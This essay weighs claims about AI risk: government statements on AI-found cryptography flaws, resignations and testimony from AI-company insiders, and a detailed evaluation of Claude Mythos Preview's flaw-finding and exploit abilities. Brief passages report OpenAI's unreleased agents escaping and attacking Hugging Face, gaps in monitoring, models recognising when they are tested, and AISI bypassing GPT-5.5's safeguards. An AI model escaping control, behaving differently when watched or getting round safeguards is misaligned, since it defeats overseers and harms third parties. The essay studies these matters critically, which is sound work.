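At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the AI future. President Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a hoax. Their administration has a large economic interest in AI. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. That August, the government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel. In December, Trump said the government would take 25% of the proceeds from Nvidia's sales of H200 chips to China.

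An administration that buys, tests and promotes AI would probably dismiss the risks whether or not they were serious, so its dismissals should hardly change a reader's mind unless officials cite test results or other evidence.

Officials can gain from warnings too. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, used the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park to present the country as a world leader in AI safety. An institute that studies AI's dangers would struggle to justify its budget if it found none. A public warning about something AI has done is stronger evidence when it comes from an administration that wants growth.

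### The cryptography statement

On 2 December 2026, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice the same day described "a significant threat". Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements. They are compatible if the danger is serious but not yet urgent. For example, a spy could record encrypted messages now and read them once an attack becomes practical.

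On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that the flaws were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and weren't an immediate threat to the public. They also said the flaws didn't affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which the US standards agency NIST designed to resist quantum computers. The companies didn't name an algorithm and are withholding their methods.

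Outsiders could check Anthropic's attack on HAWK in July by working through it. For this announcement, they have to rely on the companies and on governments. The companies benefit from the announcement, since it makes their unreleased models look extraordinarily powerful just after Anthropic's share sale and before OpenAI's. They also wrote that they had consulted the US government closely "on what to disclose and when". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the government and the companies as coordinating to calm fears. So the American statements aren't independent of one another.

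The Record reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the US had briefed, also called the discovery new and valid, said it concerned algorithms now in use, and saw no immediate threat. This confirmation is close to a second test if British mathematicians worked through the attacks, but it is mostly the same evidence again if they relied on the US briefing.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the weaknesses are real and affect cryptography in use. The NSA employs people who can check such a claim, so the reader might think there is a 90% chance that the agency would back a true claim and a 5% chance that it would back a false one. With these illustrative numbers, the likelihood ratio is 18, and the NSA's backing raises the reader's belief to 95%. A British check with a ratio of 9 would then raise it above 99%, but a British statement that only relayed the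 American one would leave it at about 95%.

The same officials' reassurance deserves much less weight. If there were no immediate threat, there is perhaps a 98% chance they would say so. But if there were one, they might still say there wasn't, to prevent a panic or to avoid prompting criminals to look for the flaw. If the chance of that is 70%, the reassurance is only 1.4 times as likely when there is no immediate threat as when there is one, and it should raise a reader's belief that there is none from 50% to 58%. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, thought the companies' statement strongly suggested that no catastrophe was imminent. The statement is weaker evidence than that, although the Financial Times also reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard.

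Acting on the warning would also be expensive. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving federal systems to post-quantum cryptography by 2035 would cost about $7.1 billion, and hurrying usually costs more. Officials would be unlikely to demand a faster move because of an attack that their own experts thought was worthless. However, the NSA already wanted the move, so it had some reason to welcome an argument for speeding it up.

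Both agencies also have an awkward history with reassurances about cryptography, because the NSA intercepts communications and so does GCHQ, which Britain's centre is part of. In 2014 NIST withdrew its support for a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted, after leaked documents strengthened suspicions that the NSA could predict its output. Readers don't have to rely on the NSA's word in the same way for the post-quantum standards, because NIST chose them through an open competition in which cryptographers around the world spent years trying to break the candidates. Those attempts don't rule out a new attack that the companies haven't described.

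Anthropic and OpenAI could make their claim easier to check without helping attackers. They could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their research papers now. When they released the papers, anyone could check the text against the fingerprint to confirm that the companies hadn't improved their results in the meantime. They could also let academic cryptographers, chosen by neither the companies nor the government, examine the attacks in secret and publish a verdict.

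Their promise to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027 is easier to check. Outsiders can see which algorithms a company's public websites use, though not what it uses internally. If those websites still depend on the old cryptography in July 2027, the companies will have either broken their promise or found the move harder than they expected.

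## Weighing what employees and former employees say

Employees of AI companies can see unreleased models, failed experiments and the arguments before a launch. Outside testers see little of this, and the public sees almost none. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. If that happened, insiders might be the only people who could report it.

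Current and former employees have interests that can lead them to understate or overstate risks. An employee with shares may keep quiet about a failure, or talk up a danger that makes the product look powerful. Current employees may fear dismissal or feel loyal to their colleagues. Former employees may have a grievance, or a new employer or cause to promote.

Confidentiality terms also distort testimony because they usually cover facts and not opinions. A former employee can say publicly that AI may kill everyone, but may not be free to publish the test result that caused the worry. This is probably one reason public resignations contain many forecasts and few details.

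Insiders also know some parts of a company much better than others. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI, and that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. He was well placed to see that. He also suspected that other departing safety researchers shared his view that OpenAI wasn't ready for what it was building, but he couldn't speak for all of them.

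### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and to keep the agreement secret. People who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude them from the occasional sales in which staff turned equity into cash.

Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. On 17 May Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, exposed the terms. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that let OpenAI take equity back. He may have signed them without noticing the provision. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it wouldn't cancel their equity,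 and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

Altman may be right that OpenAI never used the power, but a threat can silence people even if nobody carries it out. It also makes their silence weaker evidence that a company is safe. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has serious safety problems, and ten safety researchers leave without criticising it. If they were free to speak, the chance that all ten would stay silent might be 20% if the problems existed and 80% if they didn't. Their silence would then raise the reader's confidence that there were no serious problems from 50% to 80%. If criticism could cost them their savings, the chances might be 85% and 95%, and the same silence would raise that confidence only to 53%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the agreements mattered to the public as well as to the people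 who signed them.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six were anonymous, including four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts
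- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

The signatories accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because those laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated.

### What protects insiders now

California's SB 53, which also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers can't punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The danger doesn't have to involve breaking the law, but the employee needs reasonable grounds to believe it exists. The largest developers must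 also run an anonymous reporting channel.

The law's protection is narrow. A researcher who trains models may not count as someone who manages risk, and the definition of catastrophe excludes many serious failures. The law also doesn't cover warnings posted on social media or published in articles, which is how most recent warnings reached the public.

Anthropic's stock-market listing also brought its staff under the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. An engineer who thinks Anthropic has misled investors about its safeguards may therefore have more protection than one who thinks the safeguards are dangerously weak but accurately described. An SEC rule bars companies, listed or not, from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities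 violations to the SEC.

Companies have also made promises. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that it had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. That October, it promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns the same month. These promises are useful, but a company can revise its own policy. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and even a good law can't make one of them hire someone who has embarrassed a previous employer.

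### Four questions to ask about an insider's statement

1. **What could the person observe?** A researcher can report what happened in a meeting, but has no such view of the year 2036.
2. **What did speaking cost?** The loss they expected when they spoke matters more than what happened afterwards.
3. **Do documents or colleagues corroborate it?** People who repeat the same rumour count once. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) described at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI leaving publicly within about a week in February, but their exact reasons varied, so they weren't four witnesses to the same failure.
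4. **Who is silent, and why?** Colleagues may disagree, may agree but be afraid to say so, or may never have seen the events.

Three people who spoke in the autumn of 2026 make good test cases, because one had just left Anthropic, one still worked there and one had left OpenAI.

### Jacob Coxon

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, over three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both are racing towards AI that improves itself.

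Some of what Coxon said was first-hand. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that models recognising when someone is testing them was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He also said there was sometimes "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this "is not a marketing stunt". Coxon could hear what his colleagues said about this when no customers were present, though he can't know that AI will kill everyone.

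Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would force it to cut corners later. His resignation was therefore not an exposé of misconduct at Anthropic. His charge of irresponsibility is a judgement about whether anyone should be in this race, and readers can weigh it without inside information.

He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. That makes him more believable than someone who leaves after collecting a fortune, but he gave up shares he hadn't earned, which is a smaller sacrifice than the one Kokotajlo expected to make. He still had equity in OpenAI, which could gain from damage to Anthropic's reputation, but he accused OpenAI too.

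Coxon thinks the whole industry's safeguards fall short. Anthropic replied that its own were among the strongest in the industry, which could be true even if Coxon is right.

The size of his audience isn't evidence either. Fortune (2026) reported that his post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Leike's statement was better evidence about how a company treated safety work, because he had led the team he was writing about and described its shortage of computing power.

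### Evan Hubinger

Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic and replied to Coxon publicly while working there. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the probability of that happening within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

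Hubinger's admission that there is no plan is the most valuable part of his statement, because he would be among the first to know if one existed and because the admission could have put off investors shortly before Anthropic's share sale. It is close to first-hand fact, although people can disagree about what counts as a plan.

The 10% is a forecast, and readers shouldn't treat it as a measurement. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that journalists hear a number from an "alignment science lead" and assume it is an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold, who builds AI infrastructure and so has a commercial interest in the technology, is right about the lack of a track record, but the same problem affects anyone who says the risk is negligible. Readers can still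 use the number to see how worried Hubinger is and to notice if he changes it.

Benton, whom Hubinger had managed at Anthropic, wrote that Hubinger means what he says and took up this work nearly ten years ago, before language models were a way to get rich. This is good evidence of sincerity, though a friendly former colleague isn't a neutral witness. Sincerity doesn't make the estimate more accurate. Hubinger's field also attracts people who already think the danger is large, and his own work matters more if they are right.

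Giving the number probably put him at little risk of punishment by Anthropic, because its chief executive, Amodei, had already given a similar one. The company's general reply to Coxon didn't address the figure.

News reports slightly strengthened some of his words and weakened others. Stanciuc wrote that Anthropic was "not on a path" to finding a plan, which is more definite than his "not clearly on track". *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) omitted "more than" from its headline, and its summary added the condition "without proper safeguards", which isn't in the sentence giving his estimate. The summary did include his view that current risks are low, which many readers who saw only the number would have missed.

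### David Robinson

Robinson's testimony is the most useful of the three for judging how a company behaves. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He announced his departure on 3 October in an essay for The Atlantic.

David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", and that as it "sprints from one launch to the next" it fails to take the care he thinks is needed. A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). He worked on a dozen launches, so he can say whether they were rushed. His view of how much care is enough is an opinion, and so is his proposal that AI companies copy nuclear power plants,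 with layers of backup so that a single mistake can't cause a disaster. His experience of AI launches is relevant to that proposal, but it also needs support from people who have run reactors.

Robinson called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. Someone with a grievance would be less likely to write that. The praise also makes his account more informative, because he blames the pace and the culture rather than a few bad employees.

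The attack on Hugging Face and the gaps that outside testers later found in OpenAI's monitoring are good corroboration. Robinson cited the agents' escape himself, so it can't count as a second, independent discovery. He adds his view that the escape came from the way OpenAI works, not just bad luck.

According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. The company also said it was making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. That would be hard to defend as a description of the summer, but readers can treat it as a promise and check it against later incidents.

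That same week OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. The cancellation counts against the idea that OpenAI launches whatever it builds, but less against Robinson's account, because building a model and then finding that it isn't safe enough is still trial and error. To test his account further, a reader could ask other people who worked on those 12 launches how often a safety concern delayed one.

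### Whether worried staff should leave

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded employees to quit. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also admits that he once fell into motivated reasoning, playing down the risks so that he could keep doing work he loved.

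Bengio has an interest in this advice because he is also recruiting, though his argument could still be right. He founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safe AI, and tells readers that it lacks "people like you". The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

The case for staying at an AI company is that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack, as Bengio concedes. If careful people leave, less careful people may replace them. Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped by this reasoning, because by staying they may take part in enormous harm. Coxon was less sympathetic, telling TIME in a passage Bengio quotes that there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people focused on trying to make their own work safe.

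The disagreement depends mostly on whether safety staff can change important decisions. Leike's experience at OpenAI suggests that they may not get the resources their company promised. The cancelled Astra launch suggests that their tests can sometimes stop a product. The possibility that staff will resign may also give a company a reason to listen to them, but only if some are willing to leave.

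If many worried employees took Bengio's advice, the public would hear more from former insiders for a while, but their knowledge would soon go out of date. The people who remained would be less worried on average, so their agreement that a model was safe would be weaker evidence. Benton chose to join METR, where he hopes to show that independent checks on AI companies are possible. He will be freer to criticise Anthropic there, but he will see only what the companies let METR see.

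## A full check of one claim: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It described the new model as "a leap in these cyber skills" and warned that the fallout "could be severe" if such abilities spread. Through a programme of the same name, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model so they could repair important software first.

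This warning makes three claims, and each needs different evidence:

- Mythos Preview is much better than earlier models at finding flaws.
- It is much better at exploiting them, which means turning a flaw into a working attack.
- Releasing it to everyone would be dangerous.

Many flaws are impossible or very hard to exploit, so a model could be excellent at finding them and still be a poor hacker.

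In the announcement, Anthropic also committed to report publicly within 90 days on what the project had learned. It met that deadline, publishing its first results after 45 days.

### Who stood to gain

Anthropic filed confidentially for its stock-market listing about two months after the announcement, and a model too powerful to sell looks impressive to investors. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) observed that the alarm raised the company's stature, while parts of the government "clamored for access". But Anthropic was also turning away paying customers and inviting regulation. By early May the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models.

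The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* mentions critics' suspicion that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because it lacked the computing power to offer the model widely. If that was the reason, Anthropic would have restricted a harmless model too, so the restriction is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is dangerous.

Most of the partners that praised the model had financial reasons to do so. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, Broadcom and Nvidia sell the hardware that AI companies need, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against hackers. Anthropic also offered the participants up to $100 million in free use of the model. A company's report of hundreds of serious flaws in its own products is more believable than general praise, because admitting such flaws is embarrassing.

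Several of the doubters also sell security products. Stanislav Fort's company, AISLE, finds and repairs flaws using whichever AI model suits the task, so it would lose business if customers thought they needed one restricted model. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* concludes that the advantage lies in "the system, not the model", and AISLE sells such a system.

Nearly everyone said what suited them, so statements that went against the speaker's interest are worth looking for. On the day of the announcement, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, that models already on sale were "extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities", though much worse at exploiting them. Fort conceded that Mythos Preview stood apart in the inventive part of building an attack. A reader who combined these concessions in April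 would have guessed that Mythos Preview's advance was mostly in exploiting vulnerabilities.

### Finding flaws

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Developers have repaired both, so the flaws were real. But Carlini and colleagues wrote that the FFmpeg flaw wasn't critical and would be hard to exploit, a detail missing from the main announcement.

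In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It counted the high-severity and critical flaws that 21 notable organisations had recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI warned that the free credits had probably caused a surge in searching. If organisations searched several times harder than before, they might have found this many flaws with an older model.

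The Firefox web browser gives a better comparison, because its maker, Mozilla, used an older Claude model before getting Mythos Preview. Wiblin estimates in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that Mozilla fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025. That rose to about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when Mozilla had the older model and a new search system, and to 423 in April. Mozilla credited 271 of April's fixes to its work with Mythos Preview. Both models seem to have made a large difference, though Mozilla may also have searched harder in April.

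Sceptics' main counterexample is curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's 176,000 lines of code and sent the results to the project's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. The results listed five "confirmed" security flaws. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) writes that his team accepted only one, of low severity, and found that three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. He concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", but added that the model might do much better on other code.

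Curl was an unusually hard test. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in less than a year, and Epoch AI thinks they had found everything that Mythos Preview could have found. That may overrate the model, because researchers sent Stenberg more suspected flaws while he was drafting his post, and Mythos Preview had missed any that were real. But curl got only what Stenberg called an initial scan, whereas Anthropic had run the model on OpenBSD a thousand times, for just under $20,000.

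Fort tested whether small, cheap models could spot the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models recognised one in FreeBSD, another operating system, but only one model fully explained the subtler flaw in OpenBSD. However, Fort gave the models the relevant code and some background, while Mythos Preview had to search whole projects.

After a reader challenged the result, Fort also showed six models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 attempts. They had flagged the broken code every time, so they were only 1.5 times as likely to report a flaw when it was there as when it wasn't. A developer with thousands of pieces of code to check would get very little help from these reports.

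AISLE's own record is stronger evidence for Fort's argument. Since mid-2025, the company had used a range of models to find more than 180 flaws that outsiders confirmed, so a skilled team could find serious flaws with AI before Mythos Preview existed. An early user of Mythos Preview told Insurance Journal much the same, but added that the new model needed less detailed instructions.

Anthropic's counts of serious flaws also appear too high. According to a May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high-severity or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of them. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high-severity or critical.

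The software's own developers were harsher. Patrick Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, audited Anthropic's public ledger after about five months. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the flaws both Claude and the developers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high-severity or critical, while the developers rated only 51.3% that high. Developers may prefer to think their own mistakes are minor, but they also know best how people use their software.

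Garrity also doubts that nine in ten findings are real, because Anthropic had withdrawn 245 of them while developers had fixed only 202. This objection is weaker, because the withdrawn findings made up 9% of the 2,736 in the ledger, about as many as would be expected with a 91% accuracy rate, and developers hadn't yet dealt with most of the others.

Security expert Bruce Schneier went further than most sceptics. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. The Firefox figures make a flat denial hard to accept. He more fairly complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it had not disclosed.

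Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws, but the evidence doesn't show a leap over earlier models. Researchers could settle this by giving several models the same unscanned code and the same budget, then having developers judge the findings without knowing which model produced them.

### Exploiting flaws

The evidence for a large improvement in exploiting flaws is much better. Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so not all of these attacks would have worked against an ordinary user.

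Academic researchers then published two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes both. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Mythos Preview used 21 of them to run code of its own choosing, and no other model did this with any of them in the same set-up. ExploitGym uses 898 flaws in a wider range of software. Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 of them, and Opus 4.6 with 15.

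Anthropic had supported the development of both tests, and its staff ran the Claude models. ExploitBench checked the results and transcripts, which makes a simple exaggeration unlikely.

AISI ran its own tests, though it depends on Anthropic's permission for access. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

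The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once inside, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Many headlines made stronger claims. Wiblin, a podcast host, said in April that the model could "break into almost any computer on Earth", which Anthropic hadn't claimed, and later withdrew the line.

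### How two versions confused the debate

A few weeks later, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview in the same comparison, and finished the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Many people concluded that Anthropic's model was not exceptional.

But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. The Glasswing partners were using a stronger one, which Epoch AI calls the April version. AISI published new results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* after it got access to a newer version. The second simulation in the table is an attack on an industrial control system.

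| Model | Finished the 32-step company attack | Finished the industrial attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 in AISI's later report | None |

The sceptics and Anthropic's supporters were both right, but about different versions of the model that shared a name. The sceptics were describing the version AISI had first tested, and the supporters were describing the one Anthropic's partners were using, so neither group could have settled the argument by repeating its figures. Some older tests also showed little difference between the versions, because both scored close to the maximum.

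These samples are small. If the newer version of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, Mythos Preview would get six or more of those by chance about 18% of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation given the industrial attack, which no other model had finished.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure the ability to exploit flaws. It estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Because the intervals overlap slightly, the evidence is stronger that Mythos Preview beat the trend than that it beat GPT-5.5 by a wide margin.

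This estimate isn't fully independent of Anthropic. Epoch AI says that much of the jump came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulations and a test of financial software that Anthropic had helped to develop. Anthropic was involved in running the model on all of these except AISI's simulations. Its claim of a leap in exploiting flaws still holds up, because the results point the same way and the gap between 2 and 181 working attacks on Firefox is too large for ordinary bias to explain easily.

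### Whether release would have been dangerous

The third claim is harder to judge because it depends on what kind of release people have in mind. Anthropic wrote in April that it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. So it was mainly describing the danger of a release without such safeguards, which never happened.

Opinions at the time were divided. Willison (2026), an independent developer, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* on the day of the announcement that the restriction sounded necessary. The AI critic Gary Marcus guessed that the model was "probably not as bad as they say", but credited the company with restraint in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, told Insurance Journal that the model was a real advance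 but that the wider reaction went beyond what anyone knew about its effects.

James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, called some of the alarm a publicity campaign for regulatory capture. He argued that the leading cyber powers have probably had similar abilities for years, so less skilled criminals and smaller states would gain the most. But he also expected a surge in cybercrime, which is much of what Anthropic had warned about.

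Others also shared Anthropic's worry. In March, before the announcement, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reported that prominent security experts thought AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. In May, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions on hacking, but only to vetted defenders, according to *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI could have gained by mocking Anthropic's caution, so the fact that it took a similar precaution is some evidence that the danger was real. This evidence is weaker if OpenAI had noticed how much attention the precaution had won for Anthropic.

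### What happened afterwards

Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. Within a month, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 already cast doubt on this estimate. GPT-5.5 wasn't quite as good at exploiting flaws, but it was close enough to show that Anthropic had overestimated its lead. The mistake made the company look better, but it also means that the abilities spread faster than Anthropic had warned.

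The public release of GPT-5.5 also gives some idea of what might have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with safeguards, and AISI found a way around them after six hours of work. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, though AISI couldn't confirm that the final version worked. No obvious catastrophe followed. This is only weak evidence against the most frightening predictions, because GPT-5.5 was less capable of cyberattacks than Mythos, the safeguards may have stopped most criminals, and victims may not notice a break-in for months.

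Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a bigger worry. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best of them four to seven months behind the leading closed models. If that gap also applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump, so a reader should look for a test of a downloadable model on the same simulations.

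On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the company sends requests about cybersecurity to a weaker model. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its safeguards.

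On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Eighteen days later it was selling one. It may have finished its safeguards in that time, or decided that blocking nearly all cybersecurity work was good enough. But it also filed for its stock-market listing that month.

The release didn't break Anthropic's promise, which was to hold back Mythos Preview, and the company had said that safer models of the same class would follow. Anthropic still gave up potential sales by keeping its best model from most customers for nine weeks, while OpenAI sold a close rival for much of that time. In October, Anthropic was still limiting its models' full hacking abilities to security professionals who had applied for access. The delay and these limits are better evidence of sincerity than the announcement was, though a shortage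 of computing power could explain part of the delay.

The later attacks support parts of the warning. In May Google said it had caught a major criminal group that had used AI to find an unknown flaw and planned to exploit it on a large scale. It was the first such case Google had detected. In July OpenAI's unreleased agents attacked Hugging Face, and withholding a model from customers does not prevent such an attack. Anthropic's April warning was mostly about what attackers might do with such models, and much less about what the models might do inside a company's own tests.

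The most visible trouble in November seems to have come from defenders. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America had brought in 1,000 contractors to fix the flaws Mythos had found. Outages that month hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the NSA and the agency that runs American air traffic control.

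People online suspected a coordinated attack, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the country was "not under systemic attack" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that all the affected organisations denied that hackers were the cause, and that most blamed a failed upgrade or repair. Their denials aren't conclusive, because organisations would rather admit a bad update than a break-in. McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, relays a report, based on three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA told Congress the outages came from fixing gaps that AI had identified.

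If the report is right, Project Glasswing may have contributed to the outages by helping to find flaws faster than people could safely fix them. Anthropic had also urged companies to install fixes more quickly. This made sense if attackers were about to find the same flaws, but it had a downside that the April announcement hardly discussed. Marcus, who had been doubtful in April, now thought AI was partly responsible for the failures (Marcus, 2026, *Wake up! America’s infrastructure is melting*).

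Anthropic's precaution was reasonable, but nobody has shown that a general release would have been a disaster. Epoch AI seems about right in its view that if such abilities became widely available, people would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

### What each side got right

Anthropic was right that Mythos Preview was much better at turning flaws into attacks and that other companies would soon have similar models. It was wrong about how soon, and it overstated how many of the flaws were serious. It also described finding flaws and exploiting them as a single advance, which encouraged people to credit the new model with work that older models could already do.

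The sceptics were right that AI could already find more flaws than people could repair, and that the announcement was very good publicity. Some then treated the publicity as a reason to doubt everything else. Stenberg's result was good evidence about one program, and Fort's experiment about recognising a flaw when shown the right code. Neither tested whether the model could build an attack, the ability Anthropic had most reason to worry about.

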